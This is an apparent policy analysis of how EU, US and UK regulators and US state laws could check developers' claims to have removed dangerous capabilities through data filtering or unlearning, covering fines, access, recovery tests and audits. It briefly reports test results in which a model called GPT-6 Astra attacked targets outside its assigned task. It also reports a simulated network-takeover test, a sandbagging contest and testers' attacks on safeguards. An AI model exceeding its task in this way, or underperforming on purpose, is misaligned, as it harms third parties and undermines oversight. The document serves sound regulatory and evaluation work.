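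The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It also appears to have no power to impose daily penalties on model developers. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists what affects the amount of a fine, but the sentence that grants the power covers only fines. For AI systems, the amended Act allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. At that rate, the €20 billion developer would owe about €2.7 million a day, and the total would reach €600 million after 219 days. Without such a penalty, the Commission might have to adopt a second access decision and fine the developer again if it refused to comply. Article 101 doesn't rule this out, but no court has considered it.

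### When the developer refuses access

A flat refusal is the easiest breach to prove. Late or partial access should also count as a breach, because the European Commission's implementing regulation rules out both. A developer that opens its API but withholds the model checkpoint saved before unlearning has arguably failed to give access, if the decision requesting access named that checkpoint.

A fine doesn't give the evaluators the model, though, and the Commission's powers over models don't let it enter a developer's offices and copy the weights. Osborne Clarke's redline shows that the Commission has stronger powers over AI systems, such as a chatbot whose developer also built the underlying model. For those systems, the AI Office can inspect premises, order access, and order the operator to retain data and documents. These powers are for checking the duties that apply to the system, but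 the duty to mitigate systemic risk applies to the model, so a developer would object if the AI Office used a chatbot investigation to make it preserve a pretraining checkpoint.

Refusal also blocks one of the Commission's remedies. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request mitigation measures where its own evaluation "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, and that condition can't be met if the developer prevents the evaluation. The Commission can still request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, because that power doesn't depend on an evaluation, but it would have to justify that drastic step without test results.

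Refusing access has a legal consequence besides the fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, a developer of a model with systemic risk that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. A developer that relies on unlearning but won't let anyone test it has done very little to meet that requirement.

The closest precedent for blocked access is a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to the platform's public data. X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves, and its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. The precedent is imperfect because X owed access to outside researchers, whereas an AI developer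 would be refusing the regulator itself. The fine came two years after the Commission opened the case, and in that time an AI developer would probably have replaced the model in dispute.

### When the answers are false or incomplete

The Commission can fine a developer for a misleading answer without showing that the model is dangerous or that the developer meant to deceive, since negligence is enough. But Article 101(1)(b) covers only replies to a request under Article 91, so it doesn't apply to a false blog post or to a Model Report that the developer sent under the Code without being asked. The Commission should therefore ask the developer about the removal claim directly and get a written answer. A question such as "Does this model retain the knowledge, and what have you done to find out?" is harder to evade than a request for all relevant documents.

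A careful developer will reply that the model "scored 26% on WMDP-Bio". That may be accurate but incomplete if the developer omitted a fine-tuning test in which the score rose to 60%. A request for every recovery test, including abandoned ones, covers the omitted result.

Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp is a useful precedent because it also concerned a company's account of what its technology could do. In 2014, Facebook told the Commission that it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services. The Commission later found that Facebook's staff had known at the time that matching was possible, and in 2017 it fined the company €110 million, about 0.44% of its 2016 revenue. The same share of €20 billion would be roughly €90 million, far below the €600 million cap. The Commission left its approval of the merger in place.

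The case against Temu, the online marketplace, concerns incomplete answers. Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026), of the law firm Sorainen, report that the Commission sent formal objections to Temu's parent, PDD Holdings, and its EU operator over an unannounced inspection in Ireland on 2–5 December 2025. The Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information about its management, IT systems and business records. The inspection took place under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which caps fines for obstruction at 1% of turnover. That would be roughly €500 million, based on PDD's 2024 revenue of about 394 billion yuan. The objections are only a preliminary step and reached the companies more than seven months after the inspection.

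### When the test contradicts the claim

Suppose the Commission's experts test Model M, the invented model in the sample access decision. It scores 27% after unlearning and 61% after 200 steps of fine-tuning, while the checkpoint from before unlearning scores 70% after the same fine-tuning. By the formula used earlier, fine-tuning recovered 80% of the original margin over chance. The developer's claim to have removed the capability is wrong, but the Commission still has to say which rule the developer broke.

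The Commission's best case is probably under Article 55(1)(a), which requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, including adversarial testing. Researchers have shown since at least 2024 that modest fine-tuning can undo unlearning, so a developer that checked Model M only with multiple-choice questions would struggle to deny negligence. The Commission doesn't need to prove that anyone could have misused the model.

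Inadequate mitigation under Article 55(1)(b) is harder to establish. The developer can reply that users can't fine-tune Model M, that its filters block dangerous questions and that its staff monitor misuse. This is a good defence for a closed model, but a much weaker one if the developer released the weights, sells fine-tuning access, or relaxed the other safeguards because it believed the knowledge was gone. It is therefore worth asking before the test which safeguards the developer reduced, as listed in the earlier table.

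A failed test doesn't by itself show that the developer's documentation was wrong, because the documentation may accurately describe a method that didn't work. To prove the documentation wrong, the Commission needs records, such as a log showing that a filter described in the Article 53 documentation never ran on the licensed data. But if the developer told the Commission in a reply that Model M lacked the knowledge, the failed test proves that the reply was incorrect.

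For a model without systemic risk, the only remaining grounds for action are wrong documentation and incorrect replies. In every case, the developer can also argue that it was honestly mistaken. If it had tried to restore the capability using 10,000 training steps with 40 settings, and the Commission's experts needed 50,000 steps and better training text to do so, the claim would be false, but the developer might not have been negligent.

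Article 93 may matter more than the fine here, since it can change what happens to the model. It lets the Commission request measures of three kinds:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, such as correcting the documentation;
- mitigation, after an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The first item does not mention Article 55, so if Model M's safeguards are inadequate, the Commission can request better ones only on the basis of its own evaluation. A university's published recovery test is not enough, however convincing it is. The Commission therefore has a strong reason to run the official test even when outsiders have already refuted a claim.

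The developer can avoid a contested decision by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. For Model M, it could offer to restore the biology filters, stop citing unlearning in its risk assessment, and let independent evaluators run a recovery test on each new version. The Commission can make such commitments binding and close the matter. If the developer then breaks them, the Commission can reopen proceedings. However, Article 101, unlike the rules for AI systems, doesn't expressly list a broken commitment as grounds for a fine. To fine the developer, the Commission would have to argue that it had also breached Article 55 or failed to comply with a requested measure.

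### Urgent measures and the right to reply

When waiting is dangerous, the Commission can order interim measures under Article 5 of the implementing regulation if it can show an apparent breach and urgency. These can include keeping a model off the market. If Model M's developer had switched off its biology filters because of the unlearning, an order to switch them back on would be more proportionate than a ban.

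A developer might challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures, because the AI Act authorises the Commission to adopt procedural rules for evaluations and fines but doesn't mention interim measures for models. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request that a model be restricted or withdrawn, so an interim order only does this sooner. No court has ruled on the point. Article 101 also doesn't mention fines for ignoring an interim order.

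Before the Commission can impose a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing. Article 94 of the Act also applies the procedural rights from the EU's product-safety rules, which generally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority takes a measure against it, except in urgent cases.

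Twenty-one days is a short time to reply in a dispute over a recovery test. The sample access decision reserved chips for 28 days, and a developer might reasonably want to repeat the experiment before replying. If the Commission disclosed its test settings early, it would have a better answer to complaints that the time was too short.

The developer can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts named by the developer can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for internal documents and correspondence between authorities, but they must not share the contents with the developer. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them. Virology questions written for the test are a good candidate for access by these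 outside experts only, since the experts need to check the questions and the developer could train a model on them.

The developer can then go to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### American pressure and leaving the market

Most leading developers are American, and the US government treats EU fines on them as a trade issue. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Weeks after the fine on X, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

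The Commission fined Google after the reaction to the X fine, which suggests that pressure hasn't stopped it from fining American companies. But under Article 101 the Commission "may" impose fines and doesn't have to, so under pressure it could delay a case or settle for weak commitments without breaking any rule. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. She wants the AI Office to concentrate its small enforcement staff on the few developers with the most capable models. A removal claim suits that approach fairly well, because a score that the developer's own experts can reproduce is easier to defend in a trade dispute than a judgement about market fairness.

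The developer could also leave the EU market. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, €4 billion of it from the EU, the maximum fine of €600 million equals about 55 days of EU sales, so the fine alone would rarely justify leaving. A demand to open its weights to outside experts might justify it, if the developer believed that a leak would cost more than the European market is worth.

Leaving the EU market wouldn't cancel a fine for what the developer did while the model was on sale, although the Commission could have trouble collecting it from a company with no assets in Europe. It is less clear whether the Commission could still demand access to a model the developer had already withdrawn. The Commission's strongest measure, a withdrawal request under Article 93, would do little to deter a developer prepared to leave.

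A developer is less likely to leave the EU market entirely than to keep selling older models there and withhold the one in dispute. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld a multimodal Llama model from the EU because it considered the regulatory environment too unpredictable. If a developer did this, the disputed model would not be on the EU market for the Commission to test, but people elsewhere could still use it, and a biological attack planned with its help could still reach Europe.

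## Testing by agreement in the United States and the United Kingdom

The American and British institutes cannot order developers to give them access, but they have tested dozens of models, many of them before release. Under a signed memorandum, a developer gives the government's testers an early version of a model, and the testers tell the developer what they find. Some proposed bills would make testing compulsory, but for now a developer can decline without breaking any law. The European Commission, by contrast, can order a developer to give access to its model but has not publicly done so.

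### Who has signed, and what they promised

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, with what was then the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The two sides would research testing methods together, and the institute would suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

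The Trump administration kept the arrangement and renamed the institute CAISI. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added three more developers, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the administration's priorities. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies those earlier agreements as the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced all five agreements without publishing their text.

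In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses UK AISI, signs the main memoranda.

| Government body | Developer | Date | Public terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | OpenAI, Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Access before and after release, joint research, feedback to the developer |
| CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | May 2026 | Evaluation before and after release, targeted research |
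| DSIT | Anthropic | February 2025 | Voluntary cooperation through UK AISI |
| DSIT | OpenAI | July 2025 | The option of building on existing work with UK AISI |
| DSIT | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Priority technical access" for UK AISI; 36 months; not binding |
| UK AISI | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Shared data and ideas, joint publications |

The Anthropic entry comes from the technology news site DIGIT, the OpenAI entry from IT Pro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*, and the last from the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The list is probably incomplete, since ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* referred in April 2026 to agreements between UK AISI and OpenAI, Anthropic "and others". None of these announcements names Meta, so neither institute has a publicly known agreement under which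 it could check how filtering affected Muse Spark.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) shows that a signed agreement can commit a developer to little. Google DeepMind will provide "priority technical access to its frontier models", but the text does not specify which versions, how early, for how long or with which tools. It has no clause on who decides whether to publish test results or what happens if Google DeepMind stops giving access. Because taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitive processes, the government can't use its own contracts to reward access or punish a refusal.

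Most of that memorandum covers other subjects, including Gemini for civil servants, a version for English schools, and automated laboratories. The OpenAI memorandum covers possible investment in the government's AI Growth Zones. The department that runs the testing is therefore seeking investment from the companies it tests, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding.

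The joint research with Google DeepMind doesn't cover capability removal either. Its first subjects are monitoring the reasoning that models write out and AI's economic impact. Google DeepMind (2025) also lists AI's effects on people's wellbeing.

### When access begins and who publishes the results

The 2024 agreements promised access before release but set no public minimum. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a separate American review in which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The tests assess hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), so they would not cover a claim to have removed biological knowledge.

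Thirty days would be long enough for a recovery test, since the sample test of the invented Model M needed about 24,000 chip-hours and 64 chips provide about 46,000 in that time. But "up to" 30 days may mean far fewer, and the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had a week or less. Finishing the sample test in a week would take 143 chips running without a break, with no time for failed runs.

The White House finished the framework for these reviews by the start of August but has not published it. According to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report that draws on Axios, the framework was expected to cover confidentiality, insider threats, intellectual property and non-disclosure agreements. The criteria for deciding which models count would go only to the developers and researchers who need them. Neither the government nor the developers have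 to release results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

The UK government also discloses little about which models it tests. A minister told Parliament in October 2025 that UK AISI had tested over 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Another MP then asked whether it had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders can't find out whether a test happened unless UK AISI or the developer announces it.

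### What access the testers have had

Public accounts give a fairly clear picture of the access testers have had to closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps.

| Access | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Models before release | Both institutes. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of models that remained unreleased |
| Safeguards reduced or off | "Frequently" for CAISI; also UK AISI |
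| Internal details of safeguards | UK AISI, from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Reasoning traces | UK AISI, for an OpenAI safety monitor |
| Fine-tuning | None reported |
| Weights | None reported |

Much of the British evidence dates from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described the institutes' attacks on their safeguards. OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models and let it read the reasoning of the monitor that screens for biological misuse. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with its classifiers' scores. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits this "non-public tooling" with making the work possible. The testers were looking for ways around the safeguards, so they had little reason to test for what the model had never learned.

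NIST's phrase "reduced or removed safeguards" is also ambiguous. It could mean a helpful-only model, or a model that has lost its outer filters but still refuses requests. With the second kind, testers could not tell whether the model lacked a capability or was refusing to use it.

CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments with experts from across government, an advantage that private evaluators rarely have. Weapons specialists could write questions from classified material that no developer has trained on or built its keyword list around. A public benchmark can miss the same material that a developer's filter misses, and these questions would avoid that problem. But the questions, and probably the scores, would then stay secret.

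### Two tests by UK AISI

UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026 while the Commission was still seeking access to the model, shows how thorough these tests can be. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles. UK AISI also had it attempt a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which the testers estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so UK AISI did not conclude that Mythos could break into a well-defended company.

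Before GPT-6 Astra was released, UK AISI tested what the model would do without being asked. The test took place in a simulation, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against targets outside its assigned task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

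These tests are much richer than a multiple-choice exam. The testers built their own environments, ran long tasks and compared several models, and a good recovery test needs the same skills. But both tests covered only abilities and behaviour that the model showed when prompted. If Anthropic had claimed to have removed Mythos's hacking ability, the April results would have refuted the claim without any fine-tuning, but a poor performance would not have confirmed it.

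### No published recovery test

Neither institute had published a recovery test of a developer's filtering or unlearning claim by December 2026. A private test may have taken place, since NIST gives only a total count for most of CAISI's evaluations, but outsiders cannot rely on a test whose existence is unconfirmed.

UK AISI has the expertise to fine-tune models for testing. It took part in *Deep Ignorance* and in the sandbagging contest with Anthropic and FAR.AI, both of which involved fine-tuning. Those studies used research models or openly available weights, so the researchers needed no developer's permission to train them. To fine-tune a commercial model, UK AISI would need an agreement that allows it, and none of the published terms mentions fine-tuning.

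### Access withheld and restored in autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

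Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI nevertheless tested Astra before release, which would fit the policy if the American review came first. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which is not necessarily every new model.

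On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Britain had no legal remedy in the meantime, because the memoranda are not binding and the companies had broken no British rule by following the request.

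In April the government hired a director for the American institute, CAISI, and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. By November the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent head. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) also found that it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics shape the findings, while others argue it could bring the institute influence and money. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

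UK AISI has more money but is hard for Parliament to question. The chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. When UK AISI did confirm, it proposed a date in the parliamentary recess.

### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Taken literally, that access would be enough for a recovery test, because the developers' own researchers fine-tune models and compare checkpoints every day. It would also solve the problem of timing, because an evaluator present during training could ask for a checkpoint before unlearning starts and read the filter's logs before anyone deletes them.

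OpenAI's November agreement with four private evaluators is a step in that direction, but it concerns whether models behave as intended and may never involve a removal claim. The Associated Press points out that the companies can also limit what outside evaluators see or do without them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, is about outside auditors. The Center for AI Safety lists four voluntary commitments:

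- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
- an internal team to oversee the controls;
- an external party to assess these practices independently;
- an independent board committee to receive both sets of findings.

The external party audits safety practices, which is different from testing a model. An auditor could truthfully report that a company has a procedure for checking its data filters without finding out whether the filters removed anything.

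A former negotiator for CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment, examined the Accord's wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, which creates no obligation that a company could breach. They use "will" only for regular meetings to set standards. CFIUS had to make sure that its agreements with companies were effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and the Accord guarantees none of these.

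The government added dates on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports, from a White House statement, that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committee meet by then. The statement singles out controls meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, a response to the year's hacking incidents. It doesn't mention removed capabilities.

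### What an agreement is worth to a checker

Testing by agreement has strong advantages in timing and skill. The Commission can normally act only once a model is on the EU market, while CAISI and UK AISI can find a problem before its public release. A developer is likely to explain more to testers it has invited than to an authority that may fine it, and the institutes can report a vulnerability the day they find it, without building a legal case.

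However, the developer's control over the test is a particular problem for removal claims. A developer confident in its filter has good reason to offer the model, while one with doubts can offer a different model, or limit access to the right one to a week without fine-tuning. No law penalises the choice. If the results stay confidential, the public knows only that the developer works with a government institute, which can make a weak claim look better supported than it is.

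An official who is told that CAISI or UK AISI "tested the model" should therefore ask what the test covered. A cyber evaluation provides no evidence about virology, and testing the safeguards provides little about the knowledge behind them. An official at another public body may be able to get an answer from the institute in confidence. Otherwise the developer has to supply the report or permit its release.

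Future memoranda could deal with most of this in five clauses:

1. The developer notifies the institute before release if it intends to rely on filtering or unlearning to justify lighter safeguards.
2. It provides the release checkpoint and a helpful-only version, with hashes. For unlearning, it adds the checkpoint from just before the procedure.
3. It allows fine-tuning on its own servers for at least four weeks, without screening the examples or capping the steps.
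4. The institute may publish the model version, the fine-tuning budget and the scores before and after, but not the questions.
5. Either side may announce that the developer refused or ended access.

None of these needs legislation, and the weights would stay with the developer. The last clause would discourage refusal, because a developer that had invited the institute to test its claim could no longer withdraw quietly.

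## Relying on disclosure under US state laws

A developer that turns down CAISI or UK AISI breaks no law, but one whose models reach California, New York or Illinois has to publish information about them. Six state laws bear on capability-removal claims, but none expressly empowers a state agency to access a model and run a recovery test. The laws rely on what developers publish, on penalties for false statements and, in Illinois from 2028, on private auditors.

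### Six laws side by side

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. They apply to "frontier models", meaning general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would meet the EU threshold but fall outside all three state laws. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

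Companies that only host other developers' models or build products on them are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. A company that uses unlearning to remove virology knowledge from another developer's open-weight model would normally not be a frontier developer either, because it has used little computing power itself.

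California's AB 2013 has no size threshold. According to Goodwin (2025), it covers any person, company or public agency that makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use by Californians. The National Law Review lists exemptions for systems used only for data security or by federal bodies for national defence.

The remaining two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law in California on 9 September 2026 and regulate auditors.

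| Law | Who it covers | What a developer relying on filtering or unlearning must publish | Permitted redactions | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only | A safety framework; for each new model, summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | None required | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
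| California AB 2013, since January 2026 | Anyone offering generative AI to Californians | Whether it cleaned or modified its datasets, and why | No redaction clause | None | None of its own |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As SB 53, with the framework "in detail" | As SB 53 | None required | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
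| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with machine-readable summaries; later also a redacted audit report | As SB 53 | Yearly independent audit | As New York |
| California SB 813, rules due by 1 January 2028 | Auditors seeking state designation | Nothing | Auditors may redact their own reports | State designation of auditors, whom no developer has to hire | Loss of designation |
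| California AB 1405, registration from 2029 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Nothing | Not applicable | State registration of auditors | Removal from the registry, referral to the attorney general |

### What a developer has to reveal

Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the mitigations it applies and its use of third parties. The transparency report for each model summarises the assessments and their results. A developer could probably comply by writing that it filtered its training data, tested the model and found it below the threshold. SB 53 does not require it to publish the filter's error rate, or to run or publish a recovery test.

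The RAISE Act requires somewhat more, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same subjects. The New York State Legislature also authorised a new office in the Department of Financial Services to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could therefore try to issue a regulation requiring developers to publish recovery-test results, without a new law. A developer might object that the examples in that clause, such as information after an incident, are narrower than this.

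AB 2013 is the only one of the six that clearly requires disclosure of data preparation. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post documentation on the data used to train a system before releasing it to Californians. The documentation must say whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose. The EU template has no such question. A developer that removed virology papers to limit a model's weapons knowledge should therefore disclose the filtering and its purpose, but a high-level summary is enough, and the law doesn't require thresholds or quantities.

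Anthropic's page for Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows how little a developer may write about filtering. It mentions filtering only in passing, and that mention doesn't show whether any of the methods targeted hazardous material.

AB 2013 also treats retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes a system as a modification requiring new documentation. Unlearning could qualify, including when a small company does it to an open-weight model. The developer would have to describe the data it used but not show that the unlearning worked. According to Perkins Coie, the bill's sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted to help consumers judge how much confidence to have in a system and compare it with others, so the law was not written with weapons knowledge in mind.

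Developers could redact most of what SB 53 requires them to disclose. A developer can redact a filter's keywords as a trade secret or on public-safety grounds, but it must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI's agreements count as contracts and forbid disclosure of its tests, a developer could argue that it need not summarise those tests.

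### What the Illinois auditor checks

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as adding independent verification to the transparency rules of California and New York. Latham & Watkins (2026) confirms that neither of those states requires an audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version of New York's law dropped the audit requirement and whistleblower protections that the legislature had considered.

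The auditor verifies the developer's compliance with Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. This is mostly a check on paperwork and procedure. But Section 10 also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a thorough auditor has to ask whether a published removal claim is true.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Filter logs and past evaluations easily fit that description. Access to weights is less certain, since a developer can argue that a compliance audit doesn't require an experiment. The auditor's best response is that nobody can verify from the developer's own documents that a model lacks a capability. The developer can ban copying and require the auditor to work on site, but those restrictions would still allow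 a recovery test on the developer's machines.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials reading the first reports in 2028 can start with the passage on the auditor's method and sources. If it lists policies and interviews but no test results, the audit provides very little evidence about a removal claim.

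California's two September laws could improve audits without requiring any. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes its framework as voluntary. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, with advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups would be a good place to propose that designated auditors accept a removal claim only after a recovery test. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive, so a weak standard could help a developer in court.

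AB 1405 adds a registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with state law, and they must give the developer a signed report. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate.

### A "cannot assist" claim that turns out to be wrong

A hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion releases the weights of Model F, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, in November 2026. In its transparency report, the developer states that the model "cannot assist" with a biological weapon because of data filtering. In February 2027 a university fine-tunes the model for 500 steps, and its score on a biology test rises from 26% to 58%. An unfiltered open-weight model of similar ability scores 62% after the same training. By the formula used earlier, Model F recovered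 33 of 37 points above chance, or 89%.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general would have to show that the statement was about catastrophic risk or its management, and that it was materially false or misleading. The law excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in substantially similar form, so the developer could argue that test questions based on published papers have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. That argument is weak because the developer itself put the claim in its risk report. The developer could also argue that "cannot assist" described the model as released, not as retrained by others. But that reading makes the sentence misleading for an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain.

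The developer's best defence is the exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exception fails if the developer ran a recovery test, saw the knowledge return and published the claim anyway. If it ran no such test, it can argue that trusting a filter was reasonable because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. A developer that relied on unlearning would have a harder time, because many studies since 2024 have reversed it. With either technique, the defence weakens once the university sends the developer its results, because repeating the claim afterwards is difficult to excuse. A checker should therefore send them in writing.

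The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes of this developer's revenue. The EU's cap for a company with the same revenue in euros would be €600 million. The state laws don't define how to count violations when the same sentence appears in several documents.

The university's result doesn't by itself prove a breach of AB 2013. If the developer filtered its data badly and disclosed the filtering, its documentation is correct. But filtered models rarely recover in 500 steps, so the result is a reason to ask whether the filter ran on all the data. If it didn't run, the documentation is false. AB 2013 has no penalty clause, so the state would probably have to use its general unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties for unlawful business practices.

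New York's rule on false statements is the same as California's but takes effect on 1 January 2027. The report dates from November 2026, so the state would have to argue that leaving it online repeats the statement. A new statement in February, such as a blog post disputing the university's work, would avoid that problem. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

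Illinois would apply the same rule and the same amounts. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the ban on false statements has no separate, later start date. The auditor would have to report the claim as a deviation if it was material and still on the developer's website in 2028.

SB 813 and AB 1405 would matter only if an auditor had approved the claim. The state could then withdraw the auditor's designation or registration.

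A smaller company could make the same claim at less risk. The ban on false statements covers every frontier developer, but the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large ones. A start-up with $300 million in revenue would break the law by making a false claim but would face no fine under it. Ordinary consumer law would still apply.

### What an attorney general can demand

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The frontier laws contain no power to subpoena documents or inspect a model, so attorneys general have to use older, general powers.

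California has the clearest powers. Sections 11180 and 11181 of the Government Code allow the head of a state department to investigate possible violations of laws within the department's jurisdiction and to subpoena papers, "tangible things" and any "writing". The Evidence Code defines a writing to include symbols recorded by any means, however stored, so a checkpoint, which is a file of recorded numbers, fits the definition. California can also require a business to hand over the evidence behind factual or safety claims in its advertising to consumers. That would be more useful if the "cannot assist" sentence appeared in marketing than if it appeared only in a technical report.

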